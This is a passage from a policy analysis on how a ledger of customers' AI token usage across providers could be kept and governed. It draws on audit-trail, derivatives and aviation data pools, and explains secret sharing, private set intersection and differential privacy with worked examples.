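An American agency could still learn most of a German firm's total model use if the firm's suppliers were American and a statute required them to report it. The agency could not readily compel reports from a French or Chinese developer with no business in the United States. A customer that wanted to keep some of its use off the American ledger could move that work to such a developer.

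Export controls let the United States regulate unusually far beyond its borders. The November rule applies to a Malaysian data center that uses covered American chips, even if the operator has never dealt with an American company. The United States could use the same method to require usage reports, but this would miss data centers that use chips outside US control. The requirement might also force an operator to choose between handing over customer information and obeying its own country's privacy law.

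Even allies may resist an American keeper. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks and kept copies of its data in the United States. After newspapers revealed the program in 2006, SWIFT reorganised its systems so that, from the end of 2009, messages within Europe stayed there. The European Parliament rejected an agreement on American access in February 2010, then accepted a second in July, under which the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each American request. AI providers could similarly keep their European customers' records in Europe.

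Tax authorities can combine a customer's accounts from several countries without giving one state everyone's records. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published in 2014, banks in more than 100 jurisdictions report foreign clients' accounts to their local tax authority, which forwards each record to the client's home country. In a similar system for AI, American, French and Japanese agencies would each collect figures from local providers and forward a German firm's entries to a German agency, which would add them up.

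This would work less evenly for AI than for bank accounts. Many of the largest developers and clouds are American, so a US agency would see most of the German firm's entries before German authorities did, and Germany would have to trust that agency to forward all of them. China would probably not accept either condition for its companies. The United States has not even joined the tax system, although it requires foreign banks to report their American clients' accounts.

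## An industry body or independent trustee as keeper

A private keeper could collect figures from providers in several countries without giving any government a list of their customers. The providers could form an industry body to keep the ledger, or appoint an independent trustee to hold the figures under fixed terms. Neither kind of keeper has a ledger of AI use today, but the leading developers exchange some data about misbehaving customers, and three of them are planning a joint standards body.

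### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit association, in 2023. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the first three were using it to share information about unauthorised distillation of their models. A longer version of the story, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, adds that OpenAI confirmed the exchange, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The purpose of the exchange is public, but its exact contents are not. Patria.cz's *OpenAI, Google a Anthropic se spojují proti čínským kopiím svých AI modelů* reported that the exchange was still limited in April because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

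The developers have published some counts separately. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using fewer accounts but drawing up to 3 million exchanges a day. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. All these figures come from the accusing companies, which lose sales if the copies succeed.

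Such counts are threat data. They cover only accounts that somebody already suspects and leave out honest customers, who account for nearly all AI use. They would also look small in a ledger. If each of the 16 million exchanges used 5,000 tokens, the three campaigns together used 80 billion tokens, less than the firm in the example buys in a day. DeepSeek's share would be 0.75 billion, below a daily reporting floor of 5 billion even if DeepSeek had used it all in one day. A keeper that ranked customers by volume would therefore investigate the firm long before DeepSeek.

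Sharing threats also suits the companies' interests in a way that sharing totals doesn't. When developer A warns developer B about a copier, both gain and neither reveals what it sells to real customers. However, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying conversations from third parties as harder to stop than direct attacks. A copier that buys honest users' conversations needs no suspicious account of its own, so neither a shared blacklist nor a ledger would reveal it.

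### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews its rules.

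The government seemed interested in an independent AI regulator at first. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering one with input from industry. Days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the design choices then being made would decide whether such a body worked.

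*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order on federal oversight failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

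OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the plan with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Nobody had confirmed a launch by late November.

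No published account gives the Authority any role in collecting usage data. 李 lists its planned tasks as supporting outside testing of models before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, working out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accrediting auditors. The founders had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's testing center. Incident reports come closest to a ledger, but they would cover what went wrong at one developer, not how much its customers used its models.

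The planned membership would also leave gaps in a ledger. The founders don't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined the three developers in signing a separate White House accord on internal oversight in September. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the six had promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The reported commitments don't mention customers' usage either.

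FINRA is still a relevant model because one of its subsidiaries runs the largest existing ledger of customers' activity across competing companies.

### Three working pools

That ledger is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which records orders for shares and options in the United States. Two other pools, one for derivatives and one for aviation safety, differ in who reports and who is in charge.

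| | Consolidated Audit Trail | Derivatives trade repositories | ASIAS (aviation safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | All US exchanges and the brokers that trade on them | Banks and other parties to a contract, under national rules | Nobody; airlines volunteer |
| Who owns the body? | The exchanges and FINRA, jointly | Mostly private companies, some of which compete | A government and industry partnership, with a nonprofit operator |
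| Who sees raw records? | Regulatory staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA | The repository and the regulators with legal access to it | The operator's analysts, under agreed limits |
| What does it cost? | About $156 million budgeted for 2026 | No single budget; firms pay fees and run their own reporting systems | Mainly public money, plus airlines' own costs |
| What went wrong? | Costs, voting and lawsuits | Regulators could not add up the records | Warnings in safety data do not always lead to action |

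### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American regulators once had to assemble a customer's trades from separate systems. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes this work as slow and prone to error, partly because the systems lacked common fields for linking records. The SEC proposed a single audit trail in 2010, in 2012 ordered the exchanges and FINRA to plan one, and approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA declared it fully working in July 2024, fourteen years after the proposal.

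Each broker and exchange reports every step of an order, including changes and cancellations. The central system follows the chain of reference numbers from one company to the next and gives the whole order a single number. It also gives each customer the same identifier at every broker. Under a design the SEC accepted in 2020, a broker converts a person's tax number into a code before sending it, and a separate part of the system converts that code again. An AI ledger could similarly match the firm's accounts at A, B and P if all three held the same company number for it.

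The CAT has gradually stopped collecting personal data. The SEC let the exchanges drop tax numbers, birth dates and account numbers in 2020, then the names, addresses and birth years of Americans in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the exchanges delete the details they already held. A regulator can still use a code to follow one customer across the market, but has to ask a broker for the customer's name.

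A ledger could work this way from the start. The keeper would see that a customer listed only by a code had used 140 billion tokens, and only then ask a provider who the customer was. Anyone who stole the records would get codes instead of a list of the largest AI customers. But with names removed from the CAT, regulators still need an older system to request customers' details, so two systems now do work that one was supposed to do.

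The SEC estimated in 2016 that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The 2025 budget was more than $248 million. The plan had allowed for 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT processed 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times as many. The exchanges and FINRA own the company that runs the CAT, Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC. Its revised *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) put cloud hosting at $21.4 million for the first quarter.

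An AI ledger could be much smaller. If 5,000 customers each used four suppliers, and the ledger held one entry per customer per supplier per day, it would hold 5,000 × 4 × 365 = 7.3 million entries a year. The CAT processed about 21 million times that many events in 2024. Its costs are a reason not to record every AI request, but they are little help in estimating what a ledger of daily totals would cost.

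After regulators asked which data they needed, the SEC approved changes in March 2026 that let the exchanges delete all data more than three years old, drop some rarely used functions and limit future spending (SEC, 2026). It expected the changes to save between $50 million and $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget.

The CAT's voting rules better show how an industry body can go wrong. Each exchange has one vote on its governing committee, even when one company owns several exchanges. FINRA has complained that four groups of exchanges controlled 21 of 27 votes. A two-thirds majority is 18, so those four could pass any measure if they voted together. Brokers help pay for the system but have no vote, only an advisory committee whose recommendations the exchanges can ignore. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that the law does not allow outsiders to vote on the governing committee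 of such a plan.

FINRA isn't neutral in this dispute, since it has one vote and its subsidiary runs the system, but others share the complaint. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, blames the system's funding and governance for insular decisions and cost overruns. In a June comment, FINRA (2026) defended the need for a consolidated audit trail but urged the SEC to learn from the sixteen years since it first proposed one.

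Brokers and exchanges have fought in court over how to pay for the CAT. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out an order on how to fund it. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* describes this as a victory for Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new funding model that charges a third of the cost to the exchanges and FINRA, a third to buyers' brokers and a third to sellers' brokers. Opponents challenged it within days. A proposed class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

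On November 20, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to take over the CAT. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data, but to the SEC or a contractor it chose. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC still considers the CAT necessary but thinks that dividing its ownership among 29 bodies (FINRA and the exchanges) has made it hard to administer. If the proposal succeeds, the largest industry-owned ledger will become a government one. The CAT's history supports giving the keeper of an AI ledger a small board that can make decisions, without basing votes on how many subsidiaries a contributor has.

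### Trade repositories

Derivatives regulators instead let several private companies keep records. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators could not tell who owed what to whom under privately negotiated derivatives. The G20 governments agreed in 2009 that the parties should report all such contracts to trade repositories, companies that store the reports for regulators.

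The reports were easier to collect than to use. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said that its staff could not find the "London Whale", a JPMorgan trader whose positions had cost the bank more than $6 billion the year before, in the agency's files. Firms had described similar contracts differently, and the agency had not specified the format tightly enough.

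Totals were also unreliable because contracts could be counted twice. Suppose an American bank and a French bank agree on a $100 million contract, and each reports it to a repository in its own country. Adding the two repositories' totals counts the contract as $200 million. Regulators can remove the duplicate only if they receive the individual reports, not just the totals, and both reports carry the same contract number. The firm's AI use would likewise be counted twice if A and P both reported the tokens that P resold.

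A US law initially kept some of the records apart by barring American repositories from sharing data with foreign regulators unless those regulators promised compensation for any lawsuits over it. Many could not lawfully make that promise, and Congress repealed the requirement in 2015.

In 2014 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, published a feasibility study of how to combine the repositories' data. It compared three approaches. The last column here applies each of them to AI use:

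| Approach | How regulators would get a total | For an AI ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Central | One new database would copy every repository's records, remove duplicates and add them up | Each provider sends its figures to one keeper, which becomes a single target for thieves |
| Federated | Records would stay in the repositories, and a central system would find and combine those needed for each query | Each provider keeps its figures but must answer every query promptly and in the same format |
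| Direct | Each authority would collect raw data from the repositories and add them up itself | Each government needs legal access to every provider and repeats the others' work |

All three approaches depend on common identifiers for parties, contracts and product types, and the study treated agreement on these as essential. The legal entity identifier came out of the same reforms. Regulators have since put much of their effort into the identifiers, and no global system for combining the records appears to have followed.

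AI providers have not yet agreed even on a unit for measuring use, so it matters whether a common format is set before or after record-keeping begins. A single keeper could set one format from the start. If several trustees competed to serve providers, each would have a commercial reason to accept whatever format its clients already used, and someone would later have to reconcile the records.

### Aviation's voluntary pool

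Since 2007, American airlines have volunteered data to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, operates it as a neutral party. Airlines supply flight-recorder data and crews' safety reports, with names removed, and a board of government and industry representatives decides what the analysts may study. The Federal Aviation Administration has agreed not to use the data to punish airlines or crews. Each airline can also compare its own rate of problems such as unstable landing approaches with the rate for the whole pool. These terms have attracted airlines that fly nearly all US commercial flights. But good data do not guarantee that anyone acts on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found that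 existing data showed more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years. A trustee for AI providers could also operate as a neutral party. It could promise not to punish providers if it published only statistics, but not if it enforced a cap.

### Who would govern and pay for an AI trustee

An AI trustee would need a board that no contributor controls. Suppose six contributors had one vote each, and cloud P's parent also owned a developer and a gateway. The parent would have three of the six votes, just as the exchange groups have several votes each in the CAT. Giving each corporate group one vote would reduce the parent's share to one in four, but contributors would still hold every vote. A majority of the directors should have no job, contract or investment with any contributor. Since the largest clouds own stakes in developers, the rule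 on investments would also have to cover shares in those cloud companies.

Large developers could still capture the board through its appointments. If the founders chose the first directors and those directors chose their successors, the founders' preferences could last for decades. An outside body, such as a court or a group that included customers and smaller developers, should fill at least the independent seats. Developers could also use their technical expertise to sway the board. One whose models produce long hidden reasoning might persuade the directors to leave reasoning tokens out of the count, which would lower its customers' totals without anyone misreporting a figure. Changes to the unit of measurement should therefore require a public explanation and a vote of the independent directors.

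None of this gives a trustee much independence if large contributors can leave whenever they lose a vote. A developer that supplies half of the tokens in the ledger would have as much influence by threatening to leave as it would with a seat on the board.

Contributors would have similar power over the trustee if they funded it. Suppose the trustee costs $10 million a year and charges contributors in proportion to the tokens they report. A developer with half the tokens would pay $5 million, and could cut the trustee's income in half by leaving. It could also lower its fee by reporting fewer tokens. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money for a testing body, which would need skilled staff and a great deal of computing power. Keeping a ledger takes much less, so the trustee would have more freedom to seek funding outside the industry.

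A limit on each contributor's share would help but would not be enough. If no corporate group could pay more than 15% and four groups dominated the market, those four would provide at most $6 million. The other $4 million would have to come from smaller providers, large customers or the public. The trustee could also collect fees two years in advance, which would give it time to replace a large contributor that left.

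The SEC's plan for the CAT separates payment from control more completely. Congress would decide how much to spend, and the SEC would recover the money through existing fees on the exchanges. National Law Review notes that the exchanges are likely to pass those fees on to brokers and their customers. For an AI trustee, a legislature could set a levy that providers could not withhold. The trustee would then depend on the legislature instead, which would be worse if the aim was to keep the government away from the records.

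### What the trustee could do with the figures

The trustee's founding document should list its permitted outputs and forbid everything else. A trustee keeping a statistics ledger might publish quarterly totals, while one keeping a cap ledger might also warn customers and notify providers when a warning fails. The SEC's proposed rule would limit the use of CAT data to authorised regulatory staff and regulatory purposes. An AI trustee needs a narrower limit, because "safety" could cover almost any search. If the board adds a purpose, contributors should be able to withdraw figures they supplied under the old terms. This right would reassure small providers, but a large developer could use it to block a change it dislikes, so it should apply only to past figures.

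Reporting should run in one direction, from contributors to the trustee, so that a large developer can't use the pooled data to watch a small rival grow. Abbott's comment to the antitrust agencies, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026), lists aggregation, anonymisation, independent administrators, clean rooms and access controls among the safeguards that make an information exchange less worrying. Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, was writing mainly about technical and privacy data, which are less sensitive than sales volumes, so a ledger would need the strictest of these safeguards.

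A one-way ledger would also remove the best reason to volunteer. Airlines join ASIAS partly to see how they compare with others, but a developer that received the same comparison would learn about its competitors' sales. The trustee could publish totals to everyone instead, though developers could read those without contributing. Contributors would therefore bear all of the ledger's costs and get almost nothing that outsiders didn't.

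Someone has to pay if the records leak or the trustee wrongly matches two customers and has one cut off. In 2020 the owners of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) proposed limiting what a broker could recover from them after a failure to no more than $500 a year. The SEC rejected the proposal in 2021. A trustee with a similar limit would have little reason to spend money on security, but without any limit, one large claim could bankrupt a small nonprofit. Compulsory insurance is probably the best compromise, with customers entitled to claim directly because a leak might hurt them more than any of their AI providers. If providers had to share the losses equally, the small ones would have the strongest reason to leave.

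An outside auditor should check the trustee's conduct, including who opened which records, whether staff deleted old ones on time and whether the published totals followed the rules. The independent directors should choose the auditor and publish its findings. Large developers could influence this choice too, since few firms can audit AI companies and the six signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire some of those firms. The trustee should avoid a firm that also audits a major contributor. The audits matter most to small providers, which cannot otherwise find out whether the trustee favours a large one.

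### Who would stay

How well a voluntary ledger would keep its members depends on what they gain or lose by leaving. A developer that leaves a threat exchange loses its rivals' warnings about fraudulent accounts, so it has a reason to stay even if nobody forces it to. It would lose nothing by leaving a statistics ledger, but it would gain little beyond some secrecy and save only a small fee.

Under a cap, leaving could be profitable. The firm wants 140 billion tokens a day, and a cap of 100 billion stops it from buying the last 40 billion. At Anthropic's October price of $0.61 per million tokens, that use is worth

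40,000 × $0.61 × 365 ≈ $8.9 million a year

A provider that left the ledger could sell the firm those tokens. If developer B left, the pooled total would fall by B's 50 billion tokens, to 90 billion. The firm would appear to comply without reducing its use, and every other customer near the cap would have a reason to buy from B. The more customers the cap constrained, the more B would earn by leaving. The remaining members would then lose sales to B and have a reason to leave too.

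Contracts could slow departures by requiring a year's notice or a deposit that members forfeit if they leave early. A stronger penalty, such as an agreement among cloud providers not to resell the models of developers that left, would look like a boycott. Governments could refuse to buy AI from non-members, which would matter to companies with large public contracts but not to a foreign developer that had none.

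FINRA avoids the problem because a broker that deals with the public usually can't leave it and stay in business. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in governing AI but can't replace public oversight. The planned Standards Authority is modeled on FINRA, but it has no law making membership compulsory and no agency reviewing its rules.

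A legislature could fill that gap by ordering every large provider to report to a trustee that met these terms. Providers could no longer threaten to leave, although they could still sue, as brokers did over the CAT. But an American trustee that collected records under a federal order might count as part of the government when customers challenged its searches. The trustee would also lose much of its advantage abroad, since a French developer might volunteer figures to an independent body but would have good reason to refuse one acting under an American reporting law.

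## Computing the total without collecting the records

A French developer that won't send its records to an American trustee might still contribute to a total if nobody else saw its figures. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs, and cryptographers have understood the theory since the 1980s. Several organisations do the keeper's job together, and none of them can read, sell or leak the figures on its own.

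### Splitting figures into shares

The simplest method is additive secret sharing. Suppose A reports 70 billion tokens for the firm, including cloud P's resales, while B reports 50 billion and Q reports 20 billion. Three organisations each run a server, and none has a reason to help the others cheat. The servers count in billions and work modulo 1,000, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. So 1,070 becomes 70, and −615 becomes 385.

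To hide its 70, A picks two random numbers between 0 and 999, say 417 and 268. It then calculates a third number that brings the sum to 70:

70 − 417 − 268 = −615, which becomes 385

These three numbers are A's shares, and A sends one to each server. B and Q do the same with their own random numbers, and each server adds up the shares it receives:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum of the row |
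|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 417 | 268 | 385 | 1,070, or 70 |
| B's shares | 903 | 154 | 993 | 2,050, or 50 |
| Q's shares | 336 | 871 | 813 | 2,020, or 20 |
| Partial sum | 1,656, or 656 | 1,293, or 293 | 2,191, or 191 | 1,140, or 140 |

The servers publish only their partial sums: 656, 293 and 191. Anyone can add these to get 1,140, or 140 after dropping the thousand. Each server has seen one column of the table and no complete row.

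The operator of server 3 can't work out A's figure from the number 385, because every figure from 0 to 999 fits it equally well. Even if the operators of servers 1 and 2 combined their shares, the third share could still be anything. The operators can recover A's figure only by pooling all three shares, so one honest operator is enough to protect it.

The modulus must be larger than any possible total, since a total of 1,140 billion would also appear as 140 billion. All three servers must deliver their partial sums, so one broken machine could stop the ledger for a day. Shamir's secret sharing, a variant from 1979, can let any two of three servers recover the result, but any two operators could then also recover A's figure.

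### The Boston wage-gap study

Companies in Boston have used a two-party version of this method for a decade. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure pay gaps across the city's employers, but Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that at first no outside organisation would accept the risk of holding the raw salary data. In the solution described in Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage*, each company adds a huge random number to its pay totals and sends the disguised totals to the university. The random numbers go to an independent third party, which gives the university only their sum. The university subtracts this from the sum of the disguised totals to get the true total for all companies.

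In 2017 the study covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the workforce in Greater Boston. It found that white women earned 75 cents for every dollar a white man earned, and Hispanic women 49 cents, a wider gap than federal statistics had suggested. The latest round covered about 125,000 employees at 101 organisations. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) puts the gap between men and women at 12 cents in 2025, down from 21 cents in 2023. Participation is voluntary, so some of that change may come from which employers took part.

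A 2024 Massachusetts law extended the reporting to employers with 100 or more workers, and the state adopted the university's platform. In Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*, the project's lead cryptographer, Mayank Varia, estimates participation in the first statewide round at 30 to 40%. Most employers therefore did not take part, despite strong secrecy and a legal duty to report. An AI ledger would have far fewer contributors to follow up with, but each missing one would matter more.

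The project closest in size is one that Lapets and colleagues ran in March 2018, in which nine companies totalled their dealings with minority-owned businesses. One company's figure exceeded the software's maximum of 2<sup>32</sup> − 1, or about 4.3 billion, and caused an error. Lapets and colleagues recovered from it, but they warn that mistakes are often impossible to correct when nobody can see who made them. The same software would have failed on A's 70 billion tokens if A had entered the figure in tokens instead of billions of tokens.

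The Boston method also assumes that the two organisations follow the instructions and don't collude. This assumption is reasonable when both want the study to succeed and neither would profit from learning one company's payroll. It would be a poor one if cloud P ran one server for an AI ledger and a developer it had invested in ran another.

### Revealing only "over" or "under"

To enforce a cap of 100 billion, the servers can keep the total in shares and reveal only whether it exceeds 100.

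The firm is over the cap if 100 minus its total is negative. In arithmetic modulo 1,000, the servers can treat results from 500 to 999 as negative numbers, which works for totals up to 600. Each server can calculate its share of the difference alone:

- server 1: 100 − 656 = −556, or 444
- server 2: −293, or 707
- server 3: −191, or 809

These add up to 1,960, which is 960 modulo 1,000 and stands for −40. Publishing 960 would reveal the total, so the servers must compute whether the hidden number is at least 500 without revealing it.

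The servers first create a random number *r* that none of them knows, and hold both *r* and its binary digits in shares. Suppose *r* is 275. The servers add *r* to the hidden difference and publish the result, which is 960 + 275 = 1,235 and wraps around to 235. Because *r* is random, 235 reveals nothing about the firm. Given that result, the difference is negative exactly when *r* is between 236 and 735. The servers compare the hidden digits of *r* with those two limits and publish only whether *r* is in the range. Here it is, so the answer is "over".

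The servers can add shares without communicating, but comparing digits requires multiplication, for which they have to exchange messages. These exchanges take most of the time.

A dishonest operator could also change the answer. If server 3 used a partial sum of 131 instead of 191, the total would come out as 80, and the firm would appear to comply. Stronger protocols attach a hidden check to each share so the other servers notice such a change. These protocols take more computing, but a cap worth millions of dollars to a supplier probably needs them. They can't detect a false figure that B itself entered.

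### Estonia's linked tax and education records

A study in Estonia gives a better idea of what it takes to do more than addition. The country's technology companies wanted to know whether students who worked during their degrees were more likely to drop out. To find out, statisticians had to link education and tax records, but secrecy rules prevented the tax board from handing over individual incomes. In *Students and Taxes*, Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues (2016) describe how they split both databases into shares held by three servers. A state information agency, the finance ministry's technology centre and Cybernetica, the company that made the software, each ran one server.

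The servers processed 10,495,760 tax records and 623,361 education records. Preparing them for analysis took 384 hours and 35 minutes of running time, or about 16 days. Grouping tax payments by person and month took more than half of that time. The same steps had taken only 60 hours on a laboratory network, with a larger set of artificial data. The study took longer largely because the servers had to send messages between data centers. Cybernetica moved its server closer to the others partway through the study.

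The statisticians finished their analysis, and the operators deleted the shares on July 1, 2015. The statisticians ran a parallel study using the tax board's usual method, which leaves out groups of fewer than three people. That method lost 10% to 30% of the sample, depending on the group, while secret sharing lost none.

A ledger of 5,000 customers with four suppliers each would receive 20,000 entries a day, about one five-hundredth the number of Estonian tax records. It would mostly add them, then make one comparison per customer. It could very likely finish well within a day, even with checks against dishonest servers. Stopping a request in progress would be harder. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns in *Secure multi-party computation* that the extra processing and communication can slow down uses that need an immediate response.

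Bogdanov and colleagues left one step unprotected. The education ministry sent the list of students' ID numbers directly to the tax board so the board knew whose records to include. The researchers could have done the matching in shares too, but they considered the project difficult enough already. Cybernetica's *National special education data analysed securely* reports that a second Estonian study, on pupils with special needs, linked records in a new way that exposed less personal data.

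### Matching customers without exchanging names

The same difficulty arises when A and B need to recognise the firm as a common customer. Both could run its legal entity identifier through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a code of fixed length, but this would not hide the firm's identity, for the same reason that coding email addresses with a public formula fails. The world's roughly three million legal entity identifiers are all public, and an ordinary laptop can hash the full list in seconds to see which codes match. Hashing names instead would add errors, because "Ltd" and "Limited" give completely different codes.

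Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one common version, each party has a secret number and raises every entry to that power. Here is a small example in arithmetic modulo 23, in which the firm's identifier corresponds to the number 4, A's secret is 3 and B's secret is 5:

| | After the owner's secret | After the other party's secret |
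|---|---|---|
| The firm, on A's list (4) | 4<sup>3</sup> = 64, or 18 | 18<sup>5</sup>, or 3 |
| The firm, on B's list (4) | 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024, or 12 | 12<sup>3</sup> = 1,728, or 3 |
| A customer only A has (9) | 9<sup>3</sup> = 729, or 16 | 16<sup>5</sup>, or 6 |
| A customer only B has (2) | 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, or 9 | 9<sup>3</sup> = 729, or 16 |

The firm ends up as 3 on both lists because the two powers give the same result in either order. The other two customers end up as 6 and 16, so they don't match. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secrets from the values exchanged.

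This would suit developers comparing lists of fraudulent accounts, since each wants to know which accounts the other has flagged. This form is a poor fit for a ledger, though, because B would learn which of its honest customers also buy from A. Some variants hide the matches and reveal only a sum over them. Google released one, Private Join and Compute, in 2019.

With several suppliers, it is easier to give each customer a code that depends on a secret key split among several servers. A disguises the customer's identifier before sending it, each server applies its part of the key, and A removes the disguise. B follows the same steps and gets the same code for the same customer. The key servers never see the identifier, and without the complete key, nobody can hash the public list to find the names behind the codes.

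SecureDNA, a nonprofit based in Switzerland, uses this technique to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Manufacturers want to know whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus, but they have to keep their customers' designs secret. SecureDNA can't publish its list of dangerous sequences, because the list would help people who want to misuse them. Its software cuts each order into short pieces, codes them with the help of the key servers and looks for matches in a database coded with the same key. The system's designers reported testing it on 67 million base pairs of DNA from manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China.

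A participant can still use such a system to test guesses one at a time, so SecureDNA limits the number of queries. Outside researchers later found a flaw in how its servers identified one another. The flaw could have let an attacker bypass those limits, and SecureDNA changed the protocol. An AI ledger would need similar limits, or B could submit the names of companies it hoped to win as customers and check the results.

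Codes also match only when the identifiers behind them are identical, so suppliers have to look up each customer's ultimate parent before coding its identifier. Unless every supplier sends an entry for every customer, with a zero for those it doesn't serve, whoever runs the servers can still see that an unnamed customer buys from A, B and Q.

### What the total still reveals

Secret sharing protects the figures that go in, but not the result that the servers publish. If they publish the total of 140 billion, A and B can add their own figures to get 120 billion and subtract that from the total, which leaves the 20 billion that Q supplied. This works even if every server behaves correctly, and Q would never know.

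If all but one of the contributors pool their figures, they can work out the last one's. A single company can do the same if it supplies several of the figures, for instance because it owns a cloud, a developer and a gateway. Exposing one of the 114 Boston employers would have required the other 113 to cooperate, but in a market with three suppliers it takes only two.

Changes in membership can reveal figures to everyone. If the total rose from 120 billion yesterday to 140 billion today, and the only known change is that Q joined, any reader can guess what Q supplied. The servers could run tests such as the *p*% rule on the shares and withhold any total that fails. But that rule protects Q only against a single contributor, not against A and B together. With *p* at 10, the 140 billion total would pass, because the 20 billion left after removing A and B is more than 10% of A's 70 billion.

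Publishing only "over" or "under" reveals less, although repeated answers would still let B narrow down its rivals' sales to the firm.

The largest systems of this kind avoid the problem by having many contributors. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published Prio in 2017 to collect statistics from large numbers of devices. Each device splits its figure between two or more servers and attaches a proof that the figure is in an allowed range, which the servers can check without seeing the figure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used Prio to tell American health authorities how their exposure-alert apps were working. The nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt web certificates ran one server and the National Cancer Institute ran the other, so neither could read any single phone's report.

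Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force have since worked on a standard for such systems, the Distributed Aggregation Protocol. It lets whoever sets up a collection require a minimum number of reports before the servers release a sum. If the minimum is 1,000 phones, no one could realistically work out one phone's report by subtracting the others from the sum. A customer with three suppliers has too few reports for a minimum to help, so the protocol would suit a count of AI use across many thousands of businesses much better than a total for one of them.

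### Hiding a contributor with noise

Another way to prevent subtraction is to add a random amount to the total. Differential privacy measures how much protection this gives. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of inputs that differ only in one contributor's figure. A randomised method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*]

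If ε is 0.1, changing Q's figure can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. If ε is 1, the factor is 2.72. A reader who sees the published total therefore can't be confident about Q's figure, even if they also know A's and B's.

A common way to meet this definition is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharp peak at zero with the same gradual decline on both sides. The average size of the noise has to be

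largest possible change from one contributor / ε

Noise that hides one of three contributors makes the total nearly useless. Suppose any supplier might sell the firm between 0 and 100 billion tokens a day, and ε is 1. The noise then shifts a true total of 140 billion up or down by an average of 100 billion. The published figure would fall below the cap of 100 billion about one day in three, and below zero about one day in eight.

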